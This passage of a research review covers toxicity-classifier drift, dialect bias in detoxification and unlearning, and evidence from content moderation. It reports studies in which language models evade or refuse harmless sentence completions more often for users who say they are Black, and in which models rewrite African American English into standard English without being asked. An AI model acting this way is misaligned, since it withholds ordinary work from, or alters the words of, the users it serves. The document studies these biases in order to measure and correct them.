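Toxicity scores can be used to compare models only if the classifier stays the same, but Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly without announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, which supplied the provocative prompts for three of the four studies in the table. The dataset's creators had scored about 100,000 prompts with Perspective by 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic.

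The updates also affected published rankings. HELM, a public benchmark, had ranked 37 language models partly on scores from older versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, the share classified as toxic changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. Scores in newer research changed too. One detoxification method's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and the researchers found no announcement that would explain the drop.

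Unlearning studies can have the same problem. Lee and colleagues reported an average toxicity of 0.453 for the original GPT-2 Medium on the 1,199 hardest prompts, while Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues reported 0.513 for the same model and prompts. An update to Perspective or a difference in how each team generated the text could explain the gap. REPO's score of 0.206 is 55% below the first baseline and 60% below the second.

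Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date they were scored, and rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones. Nobody will be able to rescore outputs with Perspective after it closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

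Hartmann and colleagues have preserved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers can use this archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but it can't score a newly unlearned model's output. The researchers want it used only for historical comparisons. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside human labels.

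The paper also sets out ten requirements for a successor. The most relevant to unlearning is that a measuring tool should be independent of what it measures. Others require its makers to publish fixed versions, state what the tool measures and where it stops being valid, and define toxicity with the affected communities. According to the paper, no available classifier combines fixed versions with a clearly stated scope. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's definition from its training data, and OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. The paper relies on published evidence and does not test any successor.

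### Whether language-model judges avoid the same errors

Guard models and general-purpose language models are the likely replacements for toxicity classifiers. They can apply a written definition to a whole sentence, so in principle they could tell a reclaimed slur from an attack.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and rated by at least five members of the relevant community. They compared the community's judgement with the output of four moderation systems, four general-purpose models and Perspective, which served as a baseline. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. The systems built for moderation did about as well as the general-purpose models. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the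 models' explanations more than their verdicts.

The comparison is rough for some of the moderation systems. Llama Guard 3 doesn't classify slurs as reclaimed or not, so Chance and Chang counted every "unsafe" verdict as "derogatory", even though something else in the post may have triggered it. That can't explain the errors of the general-purpose models, which classified the slurs directly. Those models include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are about two years old. Newer models may do better, but they make errors too. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 over-flagged comments containing the word "you".

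Scoring quality instead of toxicity has the same problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer, were on average 4% less accurate on AAE than on the English associated with white Americans. The models also often gave higher scores to text in white-associated English. If a developer used one to grade an unlearned model, the score could rise just because the model had stopped writing AAE.

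Before relying on a judge, a developer can test it with the same statement in several dialects, an approach that *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) uses to measure how consistent judges are. It is also possible to correct for known errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines a large sample that only a language model has judged with a small one that also has reference labels. In the simplest correction of this kind, if the judge flags a share $q$ of the outputs, catches a share $r$ of the abuse and has a false positive rate of $f$, then

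$$\text{estimated share of abuse} = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

Suppose a judge flags 12% of a model's AAE outputs, with $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$. The estimate is 2.9%. If the developer had instead measured $f$ on standard English and got 0.05, the estimate would be 9.3%. The small sample therefore has to cover each dialect or group separately. It also has to include outputs from the unlearned model, because the judge's error rates may change with the kind of text the model writes.

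### Five tests for an unlearned model

A fuller evaluation would measure the abilities that label errors put at risk. Each test below compares the unlearned model with the original on the same material. The sample sizes give roughly an 80% chance of detecting damage of the stated size at the 5% significance level. They are based on assumed error rates and variation, so a developer should check them with a pilot study.

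| Test | Result that would show damage | Sample for each dialect or group |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on matched AAE and standard English | Perplexity rises 5% more on AAE | 800 pairs of texts |
| Completions of harmless identity prompts | Acceptable completions fall from 90% to 80%, with no fall for control prompts | 340 identity prompts and 340 controls |
| Recognition of abuse | Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points on hateful or on harmless text | 110 hateful and 110 harmless texts |
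| Refusals | Refusals rise from 2% to 5%, with no rise for matched requests | 930 requests and 930 matched requests |
| Blind ratings by group members | Raters prefer the original model's text in 60% of pairs instead of 50% | 200 pairs of outputs |

A developer who tests many groups risks false alarms. With ten groups and no real damage, testing each group once at the 5% significance level has about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. In their audit of filters, Stranisci and colleagues addressed this by adjusting their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

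**Perplexity.** AAE speakers should write or check both versions of each text, so that the pair differs in dialect and not in topic. If $\ell$ is the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the damage for one pair is

$$D = \left[\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}\right]_{\text{AAE}} - \left[\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}\right]_{\text{standard}}$$

The sample size of 800 is based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 for $D$. A large average $D$ is good evidence of damage, but a small one doesn't show that the model is unharmed. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that rejects some of a model's outputs. Even if the filter accepted only one in 100 million texts on some topic, the loss per token on a 500-token text would rise by at most $\ln(10^8)/500 \approx 0.04$. The model would almost never produce a text on that topic, but its perplexity would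 hardly change.

**Completions.** Comparing a model's completions of identity prompts and matched controls can detect such avoidance. An identity prompt might be "As a gay couple, we spend our Sundays", with "As a retired couple, we spend our Sundays" as its control. People then judge whether each completion is fluent, on topic and free of hostility. As in tests of classifiers, the prompts shouldn't all come from a few templates. The completions also need to be long enough to judge. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens often gave too little context, and that cutting a text off mid-word could leave "ass" at the end and trigger the classifier.

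To test recognition, the developer asks the model to classify contrast pairs such as those in HateCheck. The developer chooses the sample size by assuming that 12% of the verdicts change from right to wrong after unlearning and 2% change from wrong to right. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may not answer such questions, but a small classifier trained on its activations can measure whether the information is still there. If the model's completions get worse but its recognition does not, it has probably become less likely to write the text but kept the ability to interpret it.

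The refusal test applies only to models trained to answer requests. The developer could ask the model for a wedding toast for two men and another for a man and a woman, then compare how often it refuses each. Testing dialect requires a separate version, with the same request written in AAE and in standard English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work in which models expressed relatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when a text named their race, but negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. The refusal test needs the largest sample because refusals are rare.

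**Blind ratings.** Members of the group compare one text from each model, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. They choose the text that reads more naturally and separately mark anything harmful, so that the developer can tell a loss of quality from a reduction in abuse. At least five people should rate each pair, because members of a group disagree. More ratings of one pair can't replace more pairs, because they don't show how the models handle other prompts.

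Providing these ratings can harm the raters. When Welbl and colleagues surveyed their raters, 62% reported that the work had at some point affected their well-being more negatively than similar tasks without toxic language. Raters from a targeted group would be reading abuse aimed at themselves. Welbl and colleagues limited outputs with a Perspective score above 0.5 to 30% of the material and let raters opt out. A developer could go further by using mostly harmless prompts, which are also the most likely to reveal damage from label errors.

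## Whether models can still discuss and serve marginalized groups

Detoxification could leave a model unable to understand a group's language, discuss its concerns, recognise abuse aimed at it, or write in its dialect when asked. A model can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. For example, it might understand a post in African American English (AAE) but be able to answer only in standard English.

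The most direct evidence of damage comes from experiments published in 2021 and 2023, on models far less capable than today's. Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in models released in 2024 and 2025, but most of these researchers didn't test whether toxicity labels were the cause.

### Four ways of detoxifying GPT-2

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium, using Civil Comments as the training data for all four. They left out comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic, but a comment with a score of 0.7, like the reclaimed slur in the earlier example, still counted as toxic.

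- **DAPT** (domain-adaptive pretraining) trains the model further on non-toxic comments, so that it forgets how to write toxic ones.
- **PPLM** uses a toxicity classifier to shift the model's activations while it writes.
- **GeDi** adjusts the probability of each next word with the help of a second, smaller model.
- **Output filtering** generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

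DAPT is the closest to unlearning because it is the only one of the four methods that changes GPT-2's weights. A developer can switch off the other three and get the original model back.

Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, AAE versions of the same tweets, and 1,000 harmless tweets with identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification raised perplexity on all three sets, but more on the AAE tweets and those with identity terms. PPLM, for example, raised it 2.1-fold on white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on tweets with identity terms. These two sets also differed in topic, so identity terms may not explain the whole difference.

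Stronger detoxification widened the gap. GeDi has a setting, $\omega$, that controls its strength. In simplified form, it changes the probability of each possible next word $w$ as follows:

$$P_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P(w)\, P(\text{non-toxic} \mid w)^{\omega}$$

Suppose that GPT-2 assigns equal probability to a standard English word and an AAE word, and that the smaller model assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 of being non-toxic. The standard word becomes 1.6 times as likely as the AAE word with $\omega = 1$, and 110 times as likely with $\omega = 10$. The effect of a modest bias in the smaller model therefore grows exponentially as the developer raises $\omega$ to strengthen detoxification. In the experiment, GPT-2's perplexity on AAE was about three times its perplexity on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times after strong detoxification with GeDi.

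Crowd workers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with those from the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each variety and three workers per pair. All four methods reduced toxicity but usually lowered quality too, and quality was consistently lower after AAE prompts. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones. In one example, the narrator confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman. DAPT continued the standard English version with the man's reaction, and the AAE version with "in a dress because I'm in my 60s".

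The two versions of that prompt differ in grammar, but the AAE version also has a reclaimed form of the n-word where the standard version has "guy". If many of the pairs differ in this way, a few words could account for much of the damage, as Harris and colleagues found for toxicity classifiers. The raters were also ordinary crowd workers, who often misjudge AAE.

Xu and colleagues conclude that detoxified models struggle both to write AAE and to understand it. The evidence about understanding is weaker. PPLM, GeDi and output filtering don't change GPT-2's weights, so an irrelevant continuation may only mean that the method steered the model away from a better one. With DAPT, which does change the weights, the model may have lost some understanding, but it could also have understood the prompt and continued it badly.

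### Whether the labels caused the damage

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to labels that falsely associate AAE and identity terms with toxicity. A model trained to avoid text labelled toxic will also avoid the dialect and the terms. Four methods with little in common except their training data gave similar results, which supports this explanation.

However, the researchers took these associations from earlier studies and did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Another cause could produce the same pattern. DAPT trains the model on comments from news sites, which are probably mostly in standard English. This would pull the model towards standard English even if every label were correct, and its predictions might worsen most for a dialect that GPT-2 already predicted poorly.

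A fairly small experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers would train one copy of the model on non-toxic comments and another on a random sample of all comments. If perplexity on AAE rose equally in both, the labels would not be the cause.

The four toxicity unlearning studies compared earlier can't settle the question, because none of them tested AAE or harmless text about marginalized groups. The ToxiGen experiment did test such text, but only on a classifier.

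### Filtering out toxic text before training

Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective at toxicity thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or higher, so Perspective had rated more than 99% of the documents removed by the strictest filter as more likely harmless than toxic.

Detoxification made the models worse at predicting text in general, and the decline was larger for text about marginalized groups and for AAE tweets than for white-aligned tweets. This is better evidence against toxicity scores than the GPT-2 experiment, because the filtered models differed from the original only in their training data. But the strictest filter also left much less training data, which may reduce accuracy most on a rare dialect. Training another model on a random 22% of the documents would show how much of the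 decline came from having less text.

Filtering can also make models worse at recognising toxic text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and tested it on three datasets, including ToxiGen. Models trained on more heavily filtered data generated less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it. An inverse filter, which removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores, gave the best identification results on all three datasets.

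This result apparently arose because the models needed to read abuse to learn to recognise it. Having less training data doesn't explain the result. The inverse filter also removed about 8% of the text, and a different filter, which removed low-quality documents, improved the recognition of toxicity even when it discarded more than half of the data.

The loss may be modest, at least after fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time from the Pile, another large text collection. Books were among the sources with the most text that Perspective scored as toxic. Removing them lowered the average score on four recognition tests from 88.6 to 87.5. The researchers fine-tuned all the models on labelled examples before the tests, which may have hidden a larger initial loss. The averages also don't show whether recognition fell more for abuse of some groups than of others.

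This loss could occur even if every label were correct. A perfect filter would remove all the abuse from the training data and leave the model with no examples to learn from, so better labels would not solve the problem and could make it worse. Unlearning, however, starts from a model already trained on the abuse, so the model may still recognise insults after it stops writing them. That is more likely with DPO than with a method such as REPO, which aims to erase the information.

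### Understanding AAE

Newer models still understand AAE less well than standard English. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on exam questions that a language model had converted from standard English into AAE. All seven gave fewer correct answers to the AAE versions in every category. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85% to 71% on social science questions, but only from 64% to 62% on logic puzzles.

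Some of the converted questions had changed in meaning. One original question asked which statement about a type of computer program call is true, and its AAE version asked which one "hold weight". When the researchers had 100 converted questions translated back into standard English, about 6% no longer matched the originals. If all of those had become unanswerable, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on social science would have fallen by about 5 points, but it fell by 14.

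Much of the missing ability was still in the model. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as an experienced teacher who respects different varieties of English, its accuracy on AAE questions rose from 72% to 79%, and the gap with standard English shrank from 10.7 percentage points to 4.8. A change of prompt could not have restored an understanding of AAE that training had erased.

The same paper compares Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version with the safety training removed. Accuracy on AAE questions was 47.8% with safety training and 47.3% without it. If safety training had damaged the model's understanding of AAE, removing it might have raised accuracy. The uncensored model also explained its answers in simpler language, with a readability score of 63.6 instead of 57.3. Zhou and colleagues infer that safety training reduces the difference between dialects, because models already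 tend to give simpler explanations in response to AAE. However, they tested the uncensored model only on AAE questions, so it may give simpler explanations whatever the dialect.

This comparison is mild evidence against safety training as the cause of the accuracy gap. It doesn't test the effect of pretraining filters, because removing safety training doesn't restore text the model never read.

Models also interpret the tone of a post differently depending on its dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) translated 17,479 tweets by probable AAE speakers into standard English and asked six open-weight models whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. Gemma 3 27B gave both versions the same label 85% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B did so only 47% of the time.

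Some of that inconsistency is unrelated to dialect, since Llama often changed its answer between two AAE versions of the same tweet. The researchers therefore looked only at tweets where a model gave both AAE versions the same label and native speakers judged the second version natural. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these tweets still got a different label in standard English. This doesn't show which label was right, but a company using such a model to sort customer complaints could treat the same complaint differently depending on the customer's dialect.

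Neither study tested whether toxicity labels caused its results, and a lack of AAE in the training data could explain both. According to figures cited in *Dialect vs Demographics*, AAE makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Toxicity filters may have contributed to that scarcity, but AAE is mainly spoken, so there would be little of it in web text anyway.

### Discussing a group's concerns

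Xu and colleagues present Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam, as an example of detoxification. However, a simple list of blocked words would have had the same effect.

A model may also respond differently when users state their identity. *Dialect vs Demographics* asked two models to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on race, gender, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no such description and wrote in AAE, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to leave the sentence unfinished for a user who claimed to be Black than for one who claimed to be White.

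Only 38 of these 1,743 failures were explicit refusals, and the user who claimed to be White received 15 of them, more than any other user. In nearly all the other cases, Gemma evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. The paper nevertheless calls the failures refusals and attributes them to safety filters that react to identity words. The identity word must have caused the gap, because nothing else in the request differed, but it is unclear whether the word triggered safety training or confused the model about the task.

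The same paper argues that writing in dialect gets around these filters, but its counts don't support this for AAE. Gemma evaded 630 requests from the user who claimed to be Black, 116 requests in AAE, and 95 in standard English with no self-description. Evasions fell because the self-description was gone, and they were slightly more common in AAE than in standard English. The AAE condition also used only one sentence, written by the researchers and beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the result may not apply to the way AAE speakers write to a chatbot.

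Refusals also depend on which group a request is about. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 requests for demeaning or hateful text, inserted the names of 41 groups into each, and sent them to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. On average, the models refused most often when the target was transgender people, Mexicans, Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was men, Americans or Taoists, though GPT-4o's refusal rates did not differ significantly between genders.

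All these requests were harmful, so a high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model can no longer discuss a group. A model that refuses to write abuse of transgender women is working as its developers intended, and the problem is that it still writes the same abuse of others. The result would be more worrying if refusals also rose for harmless requests, such as those for advice on coming out to one's parents.

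Khorramrouz and Levy did not investigate the causes. False associations in toxicity labels could make a request seem more harmful when it names a group that people often attack. Developers may also have deliberately trained their models to protect those groups, in which case the labels could be correct.

### Writing in AAE

The six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tended to continue AAE text in standard English. Given the words "But I ain't doing no dishes" and a choice between "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room", five of the six chose the standard version. Across all the tweets, all six models assigned lower perplexity to standard English continuations, even after an AAE opening. A tool that uses such a model to complete or edit people's messages would tend to replace the user's own way of writing without being asked.

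Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" had the strongest association with this preference. This suggests that toxicity labels are not the main cause, because Harris and colleagues found that toxicity classifiers react mostly to swear words and slurs and hardly at all to the grammar of AAE. A general shortage of AAE in the training data, or a preference for standard English among the people who rated model answers, would fit the result better. Such a preference could also explain why reward models often score AAE lower. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers compared grammatical features with each other and not with swear words.

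Models can write AAE when asked, but studies disagree about how well. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models to produce life-story interviews and tweets in AAE, then compared the frequency of seven grammatical features with that in real interviews and tweets. The habitual "be" appeared in about 30 per 10,000 sentences in the real interviews and 5 to 14 per 10,000 in the models' interviews. Double negatives appeared in 515 per 10,000 real sentences and 23 to 231 per 10,000 of the models' sentences. The word "ain't" was about three times as common in one model's interviews as in the real ones and almost absent from another's.

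The content of the interviews was also stereotyped. Dunlap and McCoy read ten from each model and found many accounts of poverty, violent neighbourhoods, absent fathers and escape through basketball or the military. Some interviews also expressed pride in Black history and the dialect. These stereotypes could come from removing too much AAE from the training data, or from training on films and news reports in which Black characters and neighbourhoods appear mainly in such stories.

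Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They recruited 228 Black Americans to judge continuations of interviews and tweets, some by people and some by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. On a scale from −2 to 2, the raters' agreement that an interview contained features of AAE averaged 0.18 for the human text and 1.18 for GPT-4o mini's. The raters generally found the models' text neither mocking nor offensive, but they agreed slightly that Llama's tweets mocked the way some Black Americans speak. They disagreed that the human tweets did.

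Differences in the prompts explain part of the difference between the two studies. Sandoval and colleagues included two to five examples of real AAE in each prompt, after finding that models without examples often refused or ignored the instructions. Dunlap and McCoy gave none. The two teams also measured different things. One of Mixtral's continuations begins "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?", which has many respelled words but almost none of the grammar that Dunlap and McCoy counted, so text like this could be rated high for AAE features yet have a low count of them. One rater strongly agreed that this continuation made fun of Black speech.

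### What Black users want from a chatbot

A model that answers in standard English may still serve AAE speakers well. Sandoval and colleagues also asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English a system should use in seven situations, including a personal assistant, customer service, email and text messages. Participants could choose always AAE, always mainstream English, automatic matching of the user's dialect, a setting that users control, or no preference.

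Most answers favoured either mainstream English or a setting that users control. Mainstream English was more popular for email and other formal situations, while participants were more open to AAE in casual ones. They accepted automatic matching more readily for text messages than elsewhere. The sample was small and most participants had attended college, so other AAE speakers may have different preferences.

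These answers change what a developer should test. If a model writes less AAE unprompted, that may not bother many users. It would be more serious if the model failed to understand a question in AAE, rewrote a user's message in standard English, or produced a caricature when the user had chosen AAE. A developer should therefore test an unlearned model on both AAE input with no instruction about the reply and explicit requests for AAE, and report the results separately.

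### Steering a model back towards AAE

The researchers behind *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also tried to repair the preference for standard English. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Their method has three steps:

1. They gave the model 7,000 pairs of AAE and standard English openings and, at each layer, subtracted the activation for the standard version from the one for the AAE version. The average difference, scaled to length 1, is the dialect direction $\hat{v}_l$ for layer $l$.
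2. They added noise to the AAE words in other sentences and restored the original activations one layer at a time. The four layers whose restoration did most to make the model prefer AAE continuations became the layers to steer.
3. While the model was running, they changed each activation $h$ in those layers to $h + \beta w_l \hat{v}_l$, where $\beta$ sets the overall strength and $w_l$ gives more weight to the more influential layers.

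The table shows how often each model chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening. The fine-tuned models had extra training on continuations that matched the dialect of the opening.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 30% | 42% | 50% |
| Phi-3 14B | 33% | 43% | 57% |
| Phi-4 14B | 39% | 45% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 54% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 52% | 61% |
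| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 44% | 51% | 66% |

Steering worked better than fine-tuning in every model, though the steered models still chose the standard version in a third to a half of cases. The side effects were mostly small. After a standard English opening, the models chose the matching continuation about as often as before, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Perplexity on standard English rose by less than 5% in five models, but by 19% in Phi-3.

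Three native speakers of AAE also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which was which. They judged that the steered text matched the dialect better in 73% of cases and the unsteered text in 10%. They rated the steered text as exaggerated less often than the unsteered text. All three were members of the research team, so an independent panel should repeat the comparison.

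Gemma's baseline is also uncertain. In the main audit, Gemma chose the AAE continuation 63% of the time, more often than it did after steering in the table. The researchers caution against comparing figures from the two sets of tweets, but a gap of 20 points is much larger than one would expect between samples of the same collection.

Steering adds the same vector whatever the sentence, so it can't teach a model which words or constructions belong to AAE. It worked because the models already encoded that information but weren't using it. Their preference for standard English therefore reflects an ability with AAE that is closer to suppressed than lost, which fits the improvement Zhou and colleagues got from a better prompt.

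A developer could use steering in the same way to examine an unlearned model. The developer would take the dialect direction from the model before unlearning, because errors in the toxicity labels might have distorted it in the unlearned version. If steering restored natural AAE, the update had probably only suppressed the dialect, and the developer could offer it as a setting. If the model instead wrote respelled standard English or nonsense, it might have lost the knowledge, or a large update might have changed its activations too much for the old direction to work. Brief training on harmless AAE would help distinguish these two explanations.

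## What content moderation shows about the people affected

Social media companies have run toxicity classifiers and similar systems on people's posts for years. When these systems make mistakes, people lose posts or accounts, and enough have complained that researchers and journalists have investigated. Their findings show which groups report the errors and what kinds of post they lose. Only some of those findings help predict what a model would lose if a developer used similar labels for unlearning.

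### Drag queens and white nationalists

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective API to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. Many of these accounts got higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts did. The researchers read the tweets and found conventionally offensive words that meant something else in LGBTQ speech. In one tweet, a drag queen congratulates a friend: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol."

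Linguists use the term "mock impoliteness" for rude language that the context makes inoffensive. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) describes how queer people use it to strengthen friendships and to toughen themselves against the same words from hostile outsiders.

The friend in the example would presumably stay in the discussion, which by Jigsaw's definition counts against calling the tweet toxic. But Twitter also shows the tweet to strangers who don't know the joke, and some of them might leave. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that even a newcomer to drag could mistake mock impoliteness for malice. They also say mutual consent isn't enough, because two homophobes could willingly trade slurs about gay people. They would allow such language on the condition that it verifiably harms nobody, which a classifier can't establish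 from the words of one tweet.

The white nationalists' scores may be correct by that definition. The ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared posts by white supremacists with ordinary Reddit comments and concluded that platforms let "decorous but defamatory speech" persist. A calm claim that Jews secretly run the government is hateful without being rude. A more accurate toxicity classifier might therefore lower the drag queens' scores without changing the white nationalists' scores, which would rise only under a different definition of the harm.

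Comparing accounts by their average scores also doesn't show which tweets would enter a forget set. Suppose ten tweets by a drag queen all score 0.34, while a white nationalist has three tweets at 0.9 and seven at 0.02. The drag queen has the higher average, 0.34 against 0.28, but at a threshold of 0.8 only the white nationalist's three tweets at 0.9 enter the forget set. A developer would need to know what share of each group's tweets exceeds the threshold.

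### Who reports removals

On a platform, high toxicity scores harm users only if they lead to removals. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 US social media users whether a site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among transgender participants, 46% reported losing content and 19% reported losing an account, compared with 26% and 10% of cisgender participants. Black participants reported losing accounts more often than white participants (16% against 10%), but the difference in content removals narrowly missed statistical significance. Conservatives reported more removals of both kinds than moderates.

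Gay, lesbian, bisexual and queer participants had 1.17 times the odds of losing content, after the researchers accounted for other traits, including whether people were transgender. The confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 1.74, so there could be no difference or a fairly large one. The study found no clear effect, although tests of classifiers on sentences with the word "gay" would suggest one. This is a reason not to treat a classifier's error rate as a removal rate, since platforms choose their own thresholds and use other systems too.

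In a second survey, 207 people who were transgender, Black or conservative described what they had lost to content moderation. Some belonged to more than one of these groups.

| Type of removed content | Transgender (66 people) | Black (100) | Conservative (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed as "adult" although it followed the site's rules | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 10 | 7 | 1 |
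| Racial justice or experiences of racism | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Clear misinformation | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Swearing | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Slur that the writer used about themselves | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Swearing and reclaimed slurs, which account for many of the errors in toxicity labels, make up a small part of these removals. Many of the "adult" removals concerned images, such as a selfie with a taped chest or a link to a blog about genital surgery. A toxicity classifier for text would not have been involved in those removals. They are more like the mistakes a developer would make by using a guard model that also flags sexual content to choose a forget set. One removal involved only text, a Tumblr post about being gay that the site classified as adult.

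All of this is self-reported, and Haimson and colleagues had no platform records to check it against. Participants thought the platform itself was responsible for about two thirds of the content removals and blamed a volunteer moderator or administrator for 23%. Their answers don't show how many removals were automatic. The researchers also had to judge from short descriptions whether a post had broken the rules. They disclose that they are all politically liberal and that none of them is Black. This matters most for their conclusion that the conservatives' removals were largely justified and the others' often weren't.

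### Facebook's ranking of slurs

Journalists found a similar pattern in Facebook's internal documents. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) reports that the company's systems had treated "White people are stupid" the same as a racist or antisemitic slur. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, the three derogatory terms the systems removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker", ahead of slurs against Black people, Jews and transgender people. This ranking counts removals, so it partly reflects how often people posted each term, and it doesn't show how many uses of the gay slur were friendly.

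That autumn Facebook began to score attacks by how much harm it thought they did. "Gay people are disgusting" now had a higher priority for automatic removal than "Men are pigs". Contempt for white people, men or Americans still broke the rules, and users could still report it, but the software stopped deleting it automatically. Manila Bulletin's *Facebook changing 'race-blind' hate speech policy* (2020) reports that the company confirmed the change. According to the documents, it reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day.

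Facebook still regarded the spared posts as hate speech, so that figure isn't a count of errors. Some would have been plain insults. Others were the posts Black users had complained about losing, which described discrimination and criticised white people for it. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members, learned to type "wipipo" instead of "white" because the detection systems often took the word down.

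These complaints match the survey, where removals of content about racism were significantly more common among Black participants. In these cases the classifier reacts to a race paired with a negative statement, not to dialect or reclaimed slurs, and people can hardly describe racism without that pairing. If a developer used a system that treated contempt for every race alike to choose a forget set, the set would probably include first-hand accounts of discrimination.

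Language models are now taking over some of this work. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) describes a report in which GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, argues that AI systems are starting to repeat the platforms' failures, including the suppression of legitimate speech. Chance and Chang's test of how language models judge slurs, described earlier, is better evidence of the problem than an advocacy group's warning.

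### When abuse stays up

The same groups also suffer when platforms remove too little. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment, commissioned by Facebook, that found the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite Amnesty International's finding that, during the war in northern Ethiopia, Meta's algorithms amplified content targeting Tigrayans while its systems failed to detect and respond to it properly. A later Press Herald article on Facebook's internal documents reports that civil rights groups in the United States had been largely right about which hate speech stayed online.

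In *The consequences of "The Bird is Free"*, Koo, Lukito and colleagues (2025) analysed 323,440 tweets about LGBTQIA+ people from six months around Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, when the company dismantled much of its moderation. Tweets with toxicity, insults and threats increased. With that many tweets, they were presumably scored automatically, so some harmless ones, such as those with reclaimed slurs or jokes between friends, would have been counted as toxic. But these errors would have inflated the counts before the takeover too, so they can't easily explain the increase.

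Many people who face abuse want platforms to remove it. In *Drawing from justice theories to support targets of online harassment*, Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura (2020) surveyed 573 people in the United States, who favoured bans for offenders, content removal and apologies, and disliked mediation, though preferences varied with identity. According to GAY45's *Hate Becomes Evidence*, an LGBT+ organisation in Brazil brought a collective lawsuit in February 2026 against Meta, Google, X and TikTok's owner over anti-LGBT+ hate speech on their platforms.

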